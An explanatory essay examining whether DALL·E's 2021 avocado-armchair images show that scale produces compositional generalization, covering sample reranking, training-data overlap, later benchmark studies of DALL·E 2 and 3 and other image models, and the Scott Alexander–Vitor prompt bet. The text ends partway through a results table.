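# DALL·E's avocado armchair as evidence that scale yields compositional generalization

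## The 2021 demonstration and the claim built on it

DALL·E is a text-to-image model from the AI company OpenAI: a neural network that produces an image from a written description, or prompt. The announcement came on 5 January 2021 in a blog post, OpenAI's *DALL·E* (2021), made up largely of captions (OpenAI's word for prompts at the time) and pictures that the model had generated from them. One caption read "an armchair in the shape of an avocado". The pictures showed chairs that looked like halved avocados, "complete with pit pillows", in the words of a syndicated news report, SouthGATV's *A radish in a tutu walking a dog?*

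Some readers took these chairs as evidence that a simple neural network, if it is large enough and has enough training data, learns to combine familiar concepts in new ways. Compositional generalization is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts correctly because one has learned the parts and how they combine. A system doesn't demonstrate this ability if it gets a new combination right for another reason, such as having something very similar in its training data.

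The armchair comes from the blog post. The technical paper, *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues, 2021), followed in February and used other examples, such as "a tapir made of accordion". Its text and figure captions, including those in the appendices, never mention an avocado or an armchair, so the published measurements are for different prompts from the one behind the most famous picture. OpenAI never opened this first DALL·E to the public, so outsiders tested its successors and imitations instead.

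### How DALL·E produces an image

DALL·E treats a picture as a kind of text. A first network, the discrete variational autoencoder, learns to compress a 256×256-pixel image into a 32×32 grid of tokens. Each token is one symbol from a fixed vocabulary of 8,192 and roughly represents the content of one small patch of the picture. The compression loses fine detail, but it reduces almost 200,000 colour values to 1,024 tokens.

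The caption becomes tokens too, at most 256 of them, from a separate vocabulary of word fragments. OpenAI put the caption's tokens in front of the image's tokens and trained a second network on the combined sequence of up to 1,280. This second network is a transformer, the same type of network as OpenAI's language model GPT-3, with 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Its whole task is to predict each token from the ones before it:

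p(t₁, …, t₁₂₈₀) = ∏ p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

OpenAI trained the network on 250 million image-text pairs collected from the internet. Ramesh and colleagues report a batch size and number of updates that work out to about 440 million training examples, or fewer than two passes through the data.

To generate an armchair, the transformer takes the caption as input and computes a probability for each of the 8,192 symbols that could fill the first cell of the grid. It draws one symbol at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the input, and computes probabilities for the second cell. This repeats until the grid is full, and the autoencoder's decoder then turns the grid into pixels. Because the draws are random, the same caption yields a different picture each time. OpenAI therefore generated 512 samples and displayed the 32 highest-scoring ones, using another of its models, CLIP, to score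 how well each image matched the caption.

Earlier text-to-image systems often relied on complex architectures, extra training objectives, or hand-made labels that marked the parts of objects. DALL·E connects captions to images only by letting every image token draw on every caption token at each of the transformer's 64 layers. It has no component that parses the sentence, reserves a slot for each object, or ties a colour word to its noun. If the model does any of these things, it learned to do them from predicting tokens, which is why the design matters for the argument about scale.

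### Three demands that a prompt can make

"Combining concepts" covers several abilities, and a model may have one without the others.

Concept blending means merging two concepts into one object, as in the avocado armchair. Variable binding means attaching each property to the right object. OpenAI illustrated it with a hedgehog in a red hat, yellow gloves, a blue shirt and green pants. Four colours can be assigned to four pieces of clothing in 24 ways and only one is correct, so a model that draws the right things and colours but ignores which goes with which will almost always fail. A relational prompt is one whose meaning changes when the roles are swapped. "A horse riding an astronaut" contains the same words as "an astronaut riding a horse", and a model that relies on what pictures of riders usually look like will put the astronaut on top for both.

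The armchair prompt tests only whether a model can blend two objects. Swapping the two nouns would turn it into a request for an avocado in the shape of an armchair, and a good picture would look much the same. A model could therefore do well while using almost none of the sentence's structure.

Critics of neural networks had worried about structure for decades. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". They explained this by supposing that the mind manipulates symbols according to rules, so that the two thoughts share their parts and differ only in arrangement. A network that learns associations might learn one and miss the other, since nothing in its design guarantees both. They held that a network built to guarantee both would just be a symbol system running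 on different hardware. Binding and relational prompts bear on this objection much more directly than blending prompts do.

In *Why composition is DALL-E's strength, not its weakness*, the DeepMind researcher Hill pointed out that the words in ordinary phrases do not combine by any known rule. A wine hangover is a hangover that wine causes, but a college town is a town that has a college. Likewise, an "avocado chair" could be a chair in a salad or an avocado on a chair. DALL·E drew the reading that most people find natural. Hill took this as a success for neural networks in which background knowledge can shape the interpretation of every word, which rule-based systems had never done well.

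Hill distinguishes composition in this sense from systematicity, however, and concedes that DALL·E is less systematic than a young child. To improve such networks, the essay suggests letting them perceive and act in their surroundings, giving them practice on problems that set the right answer beside carefully chosen wrong ones, and improving their memory, rather than simply making the model bigger. One can therefore accept Hill's view of the armchair and still doubt that scale alone will get the hedgehog's clothes right.

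### How the press received it

MIT Technology Review ran a story headlined "This Avocado Armchair Could Be the Future of AI" on the day of the announcement, according to ETCentric's *OpenAI Unveils AI-Powered DALL-E Text-to-Image Generator*. A passage from the story, reprinted in Neatorama's *The Future Of AI Lies In An Avocado Armchair* (2021), is more careful than the headline. The researchers had picked captions for DALL·E that described objects "they thought it would not have seen before". Aditya Ramesh, who led the work, was most surprised that the model could join two unrelated concepts into "something kind of functional". The magazine then gave a rather deflating explanation for why the chairs came out so well: half an avocado already looks a bit like a high-backed armchair, with the pit as a cushion.

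Other outlets omitted the qualifier "thought". Axios' *A new AI model draws images from text* (2021) said that DALL·E could draw concepts it would never have encountered in training, such as a radish walking a dog, and closed by suggesting that artificial general intelligence might be getting closer "one doodle at a time". *Tell Me a Picture*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, listed the avocado armchair without qualification among images absent from the training data. The only search for overlaps that Ramesh and colleagues describe compared the training images with two standard test collections, not with the prompts used in the demonstration. Five days after the announcement, The Next Web's *Here’s how OpenAI’s magical DALL-E image generator works* (2021) credited the model with an ability to understand "space, time, and even logic".

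### From the armchair to scale

The theory that gave the armchair its wider significance was already circulating. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay about GPT-3, the independent writer Gwern had defended the view that simple networks acquire ever more sophisticated abilities as they are scaled up, meaning that model size, training data and training computation all increase. The view was based on an observation the essay called the "blessings of scale", that problems with simple networks tend to vanish, and the networks generalize better, once all three are very large.

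Gwern also proposed a reason this should happen. Networks are "lazy" and start with whatever is easiest to learn, usually memorizing examples or picking up surface features. A network can memorize tens of thousands of sums in the space it would need to represent addition as a procedure, but it cannot memorize every sum on the internet. With enough varied data, memorizing takes more space than the procedure does, so training pushes the network to learn the procedure instead.

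To apply the argument to pictures, suppose there are 1,000 kinds of object and 1,000 shapes. A network that stores every combination separately needs a million entries, while one that learns the objects, the shapes and a way of joining them needs about 2,000 entries and a rule. If the training data are varied enough, training should favor the second solution, which will also cover combinations that nobody has photographed. The essay does not discuss DALL·E, which did not yet exist, and it concedes that the necessary data might not exist or that abstraction might require a different architecture altogether.

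On this theory, the armchair is evidence that scale gave the model the ability to combine concepts. The object was new, so the model could not have copied it. The architecture had no machinery for combining concepts, so nobody had built the ability in. The ability must therefore have come from training, which differed from earlier training in its size. In *On Dall-E*, the software blogger rhezab (2021) describes coming to accept that scaling could improve generalization. rhezab used to complain that all OpenAI did was scale, believing this would not fix AI's weak generalization, but came to think the complaint was dumb.

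The last step is the weakest, because even if training did supply the ability, a smaller model, or the same model trained on less data, might have had it too. In preliminary experiments, Ramesh and colleagues trained smaller models, with up to 1.2 billion parameters and 3.3 million text-image pairs. They then used ten times the parameters and about 75 times the pairs, but they don't show pictures from the smaller and larger models side by side. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether a small DALL·E would have drawn a worse avocado armchair, or whether any difference came from the parameters or the data.

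Gwern (2021), a leading advocate of scaling, counted DALL·E as a point in favour of scaling but gave no argument that its pictures establish compositional generalization. In a brief entry in a list of links, *January 2021 News* groups DALL·E and CLIP under "further blessings of scale" and praises DALL·E's "remarkable generalization & combinatorial flexibility". The entry does not mention the armchair. It also credits the flexibility to "simple contrastive training" on 400 million examples, which describes CLIP. Contrastive training teaches a network to tell which text belongs to which image, whereas DALL·E learned by predicting tokens, on 250 million pairs. The attribution can be read charitably, since OpenAI used CLIP to select the DALL·E samples it displayed.

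### What the paper measured

The paper's measurements are for more ordinary scenes. Ramesh and colleagues took 1,000 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with descriptions, such as one of a man crossing a street with a stop sign in the foreground. For each caption, five paid workers compared an image from DALL·E with one from DF-GAN, an earlier system trained on MS-COCO itself. The majority found DALL·E's image more realistic 90% of the time and a better match for the caption 93% of the time, although DALL·E had never trained on the collection's captions. Its training data turned out to include about a fifth of the MS-COCO test photographs, but leaving them out made no significant difference to the paper's automatic image-quality scores.

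This result is strong evidence of one kind of generalization, since a model trained on miscellaneous internet pictures beat a specialist at the specialist's own task. It provides little evidence about new combinations, because a street with a stop sign is the sort of scene that 250 million internet images contain. The two systems also differ in architecture, training method and size, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of scale.

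DALL·E lost this advantage on photographs of birds. The paper's automatic measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images, with lower scores being better. DALL·E scored within 2 points of the best earlier system on MS-COCO, but trailed the best earlier system by nearly 40 points on CUB, a specialized collection of bird images. Ramesh and colleagues suspected that a general model is less likely to compare well on such specialized images, and suggested further training on them as a remedy.

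"Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation" bases its comments on unusual combinations on inspection of samples. For "a tapir made of accordion", DALL·E sometimes drew a tapir with an accordion for a body, and sometimes an accordion with parts shaped like a trunk or legs. The paper says this suggests "a rudimentary ability to compose unusual concepts". The model was inconsistent at drawing a baby hedgehog in a Christmas sweater walking a dog, which requires putting the sweater on the hedgehog and not the dog. The paper concludes that "scale can lead to improved generalization", citing DALL·E's results against earlier specialized systems and the range of things a single model could do. It does not claim that scale had given DALL·E a general ability to combine concepts.

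## What the published images can and cannot show

The paper's claims were modest, so the stronger reading of the armchair rests on the pictures in the blog post, which went through several rounds of selection before anyone outside OpenAI saw them.

### How OpenAI selected the pictures

Each interactive panel in the post showed the 32 samples out of 512 that CLIP scored highest, a procedure called reranking. OpenAI said it did no manual cherry-picking except for the thumbnails and the standalone images outside the panels, and those standalone images are the ones that circulated.

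It is easy to underestimate what 512 attempts can do. Suppose that only 1% of the model's attempts at some caption are right. The chance of at least one success is then

1 − 0.99⁵¹² ≈ 99.4%

and on average there will be five. Even a model that succeeds once in 740 attempts has an even chance of producing a good picture. One good armchair therefore reveals almost nothing about how often the model succeeds.

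If all 32 pictures in a panel are right, then at least 32 of the 512 samples were right, or 6.25%. This is only a minimum, because the 480 unpublished samples could be all right or all wrong. The minimum is lower if any of the 32 pictures are wrong, and OpenAI conceded that captions like the armchair's sometimes produced two separate items instead of one merged object.

The armchair still proves that the model can produce such an object. Each picture consists of 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 8,192, which allows about 10⁴⁰⁰⁷ different grids. Picking the best of 512 images can make a one-in-500 result look routine, but it can't produce an armchair from random grids. Choosing one image out of 512 contributes at most 9 bits of information, and a single token can carry 13, so nearly everything in the picture has to come from DALL·E.

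Selection could improve the results much more for a prompt that tests variable binding. Suppose that, for the hedgehog with four colours and four pieces of clothing, a model always draws the right clothes and colours but pairs them at random. One sample in 24 would be correct, or about 21 out of 512. A selector that could recognize those 21 would put them all in the 32-picture panel, making two thirds of the published pictures correct. With a red cube beside a blue one, random pairing would yield about 256 correct samples, enough to fill the panel eight times over. CLIP may not be able to recognize the correct samples, but a good panel for such a prompt cannot show whether DALL·E or CLIP did the binding.

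The published images were the output of two trained models, since DALL·E generated the candidates and CLIP ranked them to select which were shown. OpenAI described this reranking as a kind of "language-guided search" that can have a dramatic impact on sample quality. CLIP also encodes some information about odd combinations. In *CLIPig animal transfer* (2021), a hobbyist without access to DALL·E redid the post's blends of animals and objects using CLIP alone to guide an image generator.

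Ramesh and colleagues used CLIP to rerank 512 samples for their quantitative results unless they stated otherwise. These include the paper's headline result, in which DALL·E beat DF-GAN in 90% of realism comparisons, and they describe no such selection for DF-GAN. Their automatic scores improved as CLIP had more samples to choose from, with diminishing returns after 32. That improvement comes from drawing more pictures, not from a bigger model, more training data or longer training. For the figure with the accordion tapir and the hedgehog in the Christmas sweater, they also lowered the sampling temperature, which makes the model more likely to pick its most probable tokens.

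### Who chose the captions

OpenAI also chose the captions and sometimes adjusted their wording. It found that repeating a caption, sometimes with alternative phrasings, made the results more consistent, and that adding "professional high quality" before "illustration" sometimes helped. Weights & Biases' *DALL-E Mini Explained*, written by the team behind a small open imitation, notes that one prompt contained three consecutive requests for a storefront with the word "openai" on it, followed by "openai storefront". Adjusting prompts this way is reasonable, but it means the published images show what the model does with wordings that worked.

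In fairness, OpenAI selected the samples automatically and disclosed that it had done so. Readers could also swap words in the captions using drop-down lists, turning the avocado armchair into, say, a clock in the form of a Rubik's cube. If a reader picks the object and the shape, and the panel still looks good, then one lucky pairing can't explain the success. OpenAI's post covered hundreds of prompts, many of them very weird, and included failures, as AI Weirdness' *The drawings of DALL-E* noted with approval. In one failure, the model was supposed to redraw a teapot as broken but seemed to confuse "broken" with "cursed".

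But the lists led only to pictures that OpenAI had generated in advance, and nobody outside the company could enter their own captions. The closest thing to an outside test was in CNN Business's syndicated report *A radish in a tutu walking a dog?*, for which OpenAI ran four captions that CNN sent in. The pictures showed pandas calmly eating cotton candy and a roughly recognizable Empire State Building at sunset. Only one of the boats had a very clear "happy birthday" written on it, and many of the pictures of a flamingo playing tennis with a cat looked strange. Four captions are far too few to estimate a success rate, but the mixed results fit Ramesh's description of the model to CNN as successful at some things and "kind of brittle" at others.

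### Whether the armchair was new

The armchair is evidence of generalization only if the training data contained nothing very similar. Outsiders can't check this directly, because OpenAI did not publish its collection of 250 million image-text pairs. Ramesh and colleagues searched for overlaps only with their two test collections. For each test image, they found the nearest training image using a contrastive model trained for the purpose, then set a cutoff by hand. They found a fifth of the MS-COCO photographs and 12% of the CUB bird images in the training data. They had not included MS-COCO, but another collection they used contained some of its photographs. These overlaps have no direct bearing on armchairs, but they do show that a developer's sense of what a model has not seen is much less reliable than a search.

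Mark Riedl, an AI researcher at Georgia Tech, did a rough check by Googling some of the descriptions, including "burrito animals" and "cartoon daikon", and found similar images. BBC News' *AI draws dog-walking baby radish in a tutu* reported his search and said the results suggested that DALL·E had copied some of its work. The AI Weirdness post reached the opposite conclusion from another prompt, after a search for a capybara in a wizard hat playing a grand piano found nothing that the model could have copied.

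Both may be right about their own examples, but neither example is the armchair. None of these critics and reporters cited an avocado-shaped chair from before 2021. The lack of an earlier example is weak evidence that the object was new, because searching the web is not the same as searching the training set, and the caption on a picture of such a chair might not mention it.

Outright copying is unlikely, though. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes a test on internal predecessors of DALL·E 2, but does not specify whether the original DALL·E was among them. Researchers gave a model 50,000 captions from its training data, sorted the results by similarity to the matching training images, and inspected the closest pairs by hand. They found only a few hundred true duplicates, fewer than 1%. Almost all were simple vector graphics, and all had many near-duplicates in the training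 data. If DALL·E also rarely reproduced training images, even when given their captions, it probably did not copy the 32 avocado chairs.

Even if the armchair images aren't copies, the model might have seen avocado cushions, green egg-shaped chairs and other furniture shaped like fruit, and then needed only a short step to the armchair. Riedl tried to test this by changing one of the post's prompts to something he expected to be rare in the data, a shrimp in pajamas flying a kite. The results were fuzzier and more blob-like than the images of the radish walking its dog. Riedl suggested that the model does better with common concepts, and was surprised at how many pictures of cartoon vegetables there must be online.

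A model that had learned the parts and a general way of joining them should have drawn the shrimp about as well as the radish, provided it could draw shrimps, pajamas and kites separately. Nobody reported checking whether it could, and a shrimp may be harder to draw in clothes. The comparison is suggestive, but it would take many prompts of known rarity to turn it into evidence.

### Whether blending counts as composition

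Even a new armchair might not demonstrate the ability that critics of neural networks had in mind. Success at blending is hard to score because there is no single right answer. The avocado can supply the outline, colour, texture or cushion, and a viewer will accept nearly any mixture that looks deliberate. Riedl pointed to DALL·E's attempts to combine a snail with a harmonica as failures, but admitted to not knowing how to blend them either. The armchair image also contains only one object, so the model cannot attach a property to the wrong one.

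Hill's essay treats the avocado chair as a success precisely because no known rule predicts how two nouns combine, but Hill would not accept that this makes blending trivial. Hill's best example is the lettuce hedgehog. DALL·E put the ends of the leaves where the spikes would be, merged everything into a single body, and made eyes and a nose out of specks that could pass for dirt in a salad. This requires knowing which parts of a hedgehog can correspond to which parts of a lettuce. Using an avocado's pit as a chair's cushion takes the same kind of matching, while pasting an avocado onto a chair would not.

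Classical composition, as Fodor and Pylyshyn understood it, depends on rules for combining parts. If ordinary noun phrases follow no such rules, as Hill argues, a network's success with them can't be evidence that it has learned any. Hill's defense of DALL·E's blending therefore makes the blending mostly irrelevant to the question of classical composition.

Hill's example also differs from the actual prompt. "Avocado chair" leaves the relation between the two nouns open, but OpenAI's caption specified it with the words "in the shape of". The model had less to guess than Hill's discussion implies, but its pictures don't establish that it used those words, because a model that blended any two nouns it received would have drawn the same chairs. Asking for an armchair beside an avocado would test whether the model can keep them as separate objects.

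OpenAI's account of DALL·E's failures is more informative here than the successes, because the captions involved have right and wrong answers. As more objects were added to a caption, DALL·E tended to confuse which colour belonged to which object, and the success rate fell sharply. Equivalent rewordings of a caption that worked often gave no correct pictures. For a caption describing a hedgehog in a Christmas sweater walking a dog, Ramesh and colleagues reported that the model sometimes dressed both animals, or drew a hedgehog walking a smaller hedgehog. Janelle Shane noticed on AI Weirdness that when a caption placed a cat beside a bed, the cat often ended up on the bed, where cats in photographs tend to be.

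The failed rewordings are the strongest evidence against compositional generalization, because they failed even after CLIP selected the best of 512 samples. If CLIP reliably ranked correct pictures first, a panel with no correct pictures would mean that all 512 samples were wrong. With a true success rate of 1%, that would happen only about 0.6% of the time. CLIP may well have missed some correct pictures, so the real success rates could be higher, and OpenAI didn't publish them. Still, a system that had learned what the sentence means should not succeed with one wording and fail with another.

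OpenAI found the same brittleness in a visual reasoning test, Raven's progressive matrices, in which the model has to complete a pattern. DALL·E often solved puzzles that involved continuing simple patterns or basic geometry, but it solved almost none of the hardest set. It generally did worse when the colours were inverted, which should make no difference to a person.

DALL·E was worse at drawing a green cube on a red cube on a blue cube than at drawing a lettuce hedgehog, but Hill notes, crediting Tomer Ullman, that people also struggle once a stack has more than three objects. Hill would also bet on a clear difference between four-year-olds and twelve-year-olds at sketching such scenes. On this view, systematic thinking comes partly from schooling and from handling things, and a network whose only visual input is still images has had neither. That is a good reason not to treat DALL·E's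 failures as a permanent limit of neural networks, but it doesn't support the claim that scale had already overcome them.

### The missing smaller model

Even if the armchair was new and drawing it took real compositional skill, crediting scale would require a smaller model's attempts at the same caption, and OpenAI published none. The paper's appendices include a plot from the early training of a model with 2.8 billion parameters, but the plot tracks numerical stability and has no accompanying images. In January 2021, a reader in an online discussion of the post wanted to see a bigger version, to learn how much DALL·E improved with scale, and was especially interested in the Raven's matrices. These would have suited a comparison because they have correct answers, so one could count how many a model of each size got right.

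DALL·E mini, an open imitation released that July, provides an unplanned comparison. It had about 0.4 billion parameters, while DALL·E had 27 times as many, and its builders trained it for three days on 15 million image-text pairs. They used CLIP to choose the best 8 of 128 samples to show, the same proportion as OpenAI's 32 of 512. Weights & Biases' report rates the model "great" at "a logo of an armchair in the shape of an avocado". Yet the model produced nothing relevant for "a logo of a computer" until the builders changed "logo" to "illustration". Evidently, people can't reliably judge how hard a caption is for a model by how strange it sounds to them.

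DALL·E mini produced a recognizable avocado armchair, at least as a logo, with far fewer than DALL·E's 12 billion parameters. Its builders judged DALL·E's images to be much higher in quality, and acknowledged in an earlier version of the report, *DALL·E mini*, that their model failed on several of OpenAI's published prompts. Size may account for some of those failures, but the two systems also differ in architecture and training data. DALL·E mini relied on text and image components that other groups had already trained, so its small parameter count and three days of training understate the resources used to build it.

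## Tests of whether image models follow compositional prompts

Whether an avocado armchair looks good is partly a matter of taste. A better test uses prompts with right and wrong answers and scores every image. Outsiders could not run such a test on the original DALL·E. The closest substitute is *DALL-Eval* (Cho, Zala and Bansal, 2022), which tested two open imitations.

### Open imitations of DALL·E

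DALL-E Small and minDALL-E are imitations of DALL·E that share its basic design. Cho and colleagues also tested Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, which makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step.

One test covered three skills: drawing an object of a given kind, drawing one to four of them, and placing one object above, below, left or right of another. Before the test, each model got extra training on thousands of scenes from a 3D simulator. An object-detection program then checked the models' images.

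| Model | Right object | Right number | Right arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E Small | 57.5% | 18.2% | 2.4% |
| minDALL-E | 89.9% | 47.5% | 50.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 96.2% | 37.8% | 7.9% |

The detector scored at least 96% on the simulator's own pictures, so its mistakes explain little of the gap. Stable Diffusion had the most training data of the three and drew the best objects, but it was far worse than minDALL-E at arranging them.

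The extra training makes it hard to treat even minDALL-E's 50.7% as evidence of generalization. Pairs drawn from fifteen kinds of object, in four positions, allow at most 900 combinations, and the training set for this skill had 13,500 scenes. The models had probably been trained on nearly every combination in the test, about 15 times each. More scenes wouldn't have helped much, since minDALL-E did about as well when trained on half as many.

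### DALL·E 2

DALL·E 2, OpenAI's 2022 successor to DALL·E, was the first version that outside researchers could try. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of neural networks, tested it with Davis and Aaronson in *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2* (2022). They gave it fourteen deliberately difficult prompts and looked at ten images for each. Five of the prompts produced at least one fully correct image, and none produced ten correct images.

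DALL·E 2 almost always included every object when a prompt named only two or three. Any property the prompt mentioned usually appeared somewhere in the image, though not always on the right object. One prompt described a donkey and an octopus holding opposite ends of a rope while a cat jumped over it. Every image had a donkey, a cat, a rope and some many-legged creature, but none showed more than one of the relations correctly.

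Marcus and colleagues thought success should be measured differently for different uses. An artist can pick the best of ten images, but a system that people trust with their safety must meet a much higher standard. They also said they could not assess generalization directly because OpenAI had released no details of the training set.

Conwell and Ullman (2022), in *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, ran a more systematic test. They took 15 basic relations, such as "in", "under", "pushing" and "helping", and filled in the nouns at random to get 75 prompts like "a teacup under a cylinder". To avoid picking the best images, they kept the first 18 for each prompt, then asked 169 people to click on the ones that matched. Agreement that the images matched their prompts averaged 22.2%, and was not significantly above 50% for any relation.

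Results varied widely between prompts for the same relation, which the averages don't show. Raters accepted 87% of the images for "a child touching a bowl" and 11% for "a monkey touching an iguana". DALL·E 2 could draw a spoon in a cup but had trouble with a cup on a spoon. Conwell and Ullman suspected that it succeeded with the familiar scenes because its training data contained many similar pictures. They applied the same reasoning to the famous daikon radish in a tutu, arguing that composition requires a grasp of the rules that bind things together, and that a model can put unfamiliar things together without grasping those rules.

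Leivada, Murphy and Marcus (2022) tested eight grammatical phenomena, including passives, word order, negation and ellipsis (leaving out words that the listener can fill in), and found poor performance on all of them. The prompts "the dog is chasing the man" and "the man is chasing the dog" produced images in which it was unclear who was chasing whom. When they asked for a man drinking water and a woman drinking orange juice, both people drank orange juice in every image. A request for a woman without a handbag produced one with a handbag. They concluded that these errors reflected a qualitative difference between human language processing and the AI of the time, rather than just technical details.

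### Gwern's reply: a bottleneck in DALL·E 2

Gwern's 2022 essay *Scaling Image Generation Will Work*, a response to another user's list of DALL·E 2's failures, largely attributes them to the way the system used CLIP. CLIP turns a caption into an embedding, a list of numbers that has the same length however long the caption is. DALL·E 2 generated its picture from this embedding. If the embedding loses the information about which cube is red, the part of the system that draws the picture cannot recover it.

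If an embedding were just the sum of one vector for each word, "a red cube on a blue cube" and "a blue cube on a red cube" would have identical embeddings because they contain the same words. CLIP's real embeddings do carry some information about word order, but its training does little to encourage this. CLIP learns by matching captions to images, and it rarely has to distinguish between images that contain the same objects in different relations, so it can usually find the right match from the objects alone.

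The DALL·E 2 paper, which Gwern quotes, reported that the system struggled more than GLIDE, an earlier OpenAI image model, to give two cubes different colours. OpenAI's researchers suggested that the CLIP embedding "does not explicitly bind attributes to objects". Conwell and Ullman similarly suspected that the only explicit record of word order in such a system might be a weak signal inside CLIP's text encoder.

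If this diagnosis is right, DALL·E 2's failures are weak evidence about what scale can do, and Leivada and colleagues could not infer a general limit of AI from them. But the comparison with GLIDE that Gwern cites rested on a single pair of prompts. The original DALL·E didn't have this bottleneck, since its image tokens could draw on every caption token, yet OpenAI still found that it mixed up colours as captions named more objects. The embedding probably made binding worse without being the only cause.

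Gwern expected known techniques to fix the problem, above all replacing CLIP's tiny text encoder with a proper language model. In notes added in 2023 and 2026, Gwern lists legible text and anime among the problems since solved but doesn't mention coloured cubes again.

### DALL·E 3

DALL·E 3 did much better than DALL·E 2 on relations. *Relations, Negations, and Numbers* (Conwell, Tawiah-Quashie and Ullman, 2024) repeated the earlier method with simple prompts such as "a potato under a spoon" and 178 respondents across its experiments. Average agreement for physical relations was 45%, compared with 16.9% for DALL·E 2 on similar prompts.

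According to the abstract, no type of prompt reliably passed 50% agreement. That holds for relations and negation as groups, but some individual probes passed: "near" reached 68.1%, "covering" 54%, and prompts for a single object about 75%. Agreement fell as the number of objects rose, to about 9% for six. DALL·E 3 generally drew a potato when asked for "something that is not" a potato, and agreement for negation was 12.3%. It rose to 40.7% when the language model GPT-4 rewrote the prompts first, which is how DALL·E 3 normally works. The best rewrites named a different object, so the image model didn't have to handle the "not".

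Familiar wording still seemed to matter. Conwell and colleagues split each relational prompt in two and looked up how often the halves appeared in Google Books. Prompts made of more common phrases tended to get better images, with a correlation of 0.43. They also tested a system in which GPT-4 planned a layout, with a box for each object, and a version of Stable Diffusion filled it in. Agreement was still low, at 29.4%, partly because flat boxes cannot show that a blanket hides the potato under it.

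A second study, *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (Fu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), found higher scores. It gave DALL·E 3 the original 75 DALL·E 2 prompts, rewording 25 of them because of OpenAI's content rules. Average agreement passed 80% for "on", "near" and "in", where DALL·E 2 had scored below 40%. The two studies used different objects and image settings, so their results don't really give a single success rate for DALL·E 3 on relations.

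Fu and colleagues then swapped the roles, turning a tiger chasing a rabbit into a rabbit chasing a tiger. This applies Fodor and Pylyshyn's "John loves Mary" test to images. Agreement fell significantly, with a large drop for "on", "in" and "chasing" and almost none for "near" and "touching", which mean the same thing in either direction. If DALL·E 3 had a general rule for who does what to whom, the swap should have reduced agreement much less. The model also did poorly on most prompts that joined two relations, such as a spoon tied to a box with the box near a cylinder.

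### The bet between Scott Alexander and Vitor

In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, guessed that a slightly better language model would fix most of DALL·E 2's trouble with complex prompts. A commenter named Vitor replied that the trouble came from lacking an internal model of the world, and that fixing it might require solving AI as a whole. According to the blog's post *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, they bet $100 on whether an image model would handle such prompts by June 2025.

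The five prompts were:

- a stained glass picture of a library, in which a woman has a raven on her shoulder and the raven has a key in its mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- digital art of a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

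The model would get ten tries at each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten images was right in every detail. Gwern would settle any dispute.

Three months later Alexander claimed victory with images from Google's Imagen, counting the cat, the llama and the basketball as correct. Readers objected, and Edwin Chen of the data-labelling company Surge had its professional raters judge the images. They accepted only the cat. The llama had no clear bell on its tail, and the basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew the claim. In January 2024 Surge gave DALL·E 3 two out of five. Alexander gave a set of Imagen 3 images from December 2024 three out of five, but no outside rater confirmed the score.

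On 1 June 2025 a reader ran the prompts through ChatGPT's GPT-4o, and Alexander judged all five images correct. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, accepting the basketball as red because the picture had a yellow tint. Gwern was not neutral about scaling, but the bet required only three correct images, so Alexander would have won even if two of the five had been misjudged.

The terms themselves were lenient. A model that gets a prompt right in only 20% of its images will produce at least one success in ten tries with probability

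1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

If it had that rate on all five prompts, it would win the bet about 99% of the time. A rate of 6.7% would give it an even chance. A model could therefore win while being far from reliable, so Marcus and colleagues' distinction between an artist's standard and a safety standard applies here.

But GPT-4o seems to have done much better than the terms required. Alexander reports that it produced all the winning images on the first try. A model with a 20% success rate would do that about once in 3,000 attempts, so GPT-4o's true rate on these prompts was probably above half. However, the prompts had been public for three years, and discussion of them could have been in the training data.

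Alexander took the result as support for the view that "real understanding" is deeper pattern-matching. The post also describes a prompt that GPT-4o couldn't quite draw: a fox with lipstick, a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven on its shoulder holding a key. Alexander compared this failure to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, but admitted he had no proof.

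### Current models and outdated graders

Researchers compare image models on hundreds of prompts and usually grade the images with software. GenEval, one of the most popular tests, was released in 2023 and has 553 short prompts covering single objects, pairs, counts, colours, positions and the binding of colours to objects. It uses an object detector and CLIP to check whether each image matches its prompt.

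GenEval's automatic grader is less accurate on newer models. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collected over 23,000 human judgments on images from eight models. GenEval's score for Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 2022, was within 3 points of the human score, but it gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 75.4% where people gave 93.1%. GenEval grades images with an object detector trained on ordinary photographs, in which toothbrushes appear in bathrooms and hands. When shown a correct picture of a toothbrush above a bus, the detector labelled the toothbrush a bird.

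With rewritten prompts, Gemini's score from human raters rose to 96.7%, which leaves almost no room for GenEval to measure further improvement. *EPIC* (2026) later found similar evidence when it used the language model GPT-5.5 to re-examine 227 images that GenEval's grader had failed. GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them correct.

The same problem makes scores on T2I-CompBench, another common test, hard to compare over time. *Infinity and Beyond* (2025) used the official grading software for an expanded version of the test, while *Enhancing Alignment for Unified Multimodal Models via Semantically-Grounded Supervision* (2026) graded the images with a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures.

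Kamath and colleagues built a harder replacement, GenEval 2. Its 800 prompts combine objects, attributes, counts and relations largely at random, as in "a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo". Few such scenes can exist in any training set, so success here is better evidence of generalization than success with a street scene. Human raters checked each part of a prompt separately:

| Model | Objects | Attributes | Counts | Positions | Verbs |
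|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 55.1% | 30.4% | 22.3% | 11.7% | 17.8% |
| Flux.1-dev | 88.4% | 68.3% | 55.6% | 37.0% | 44.4% |
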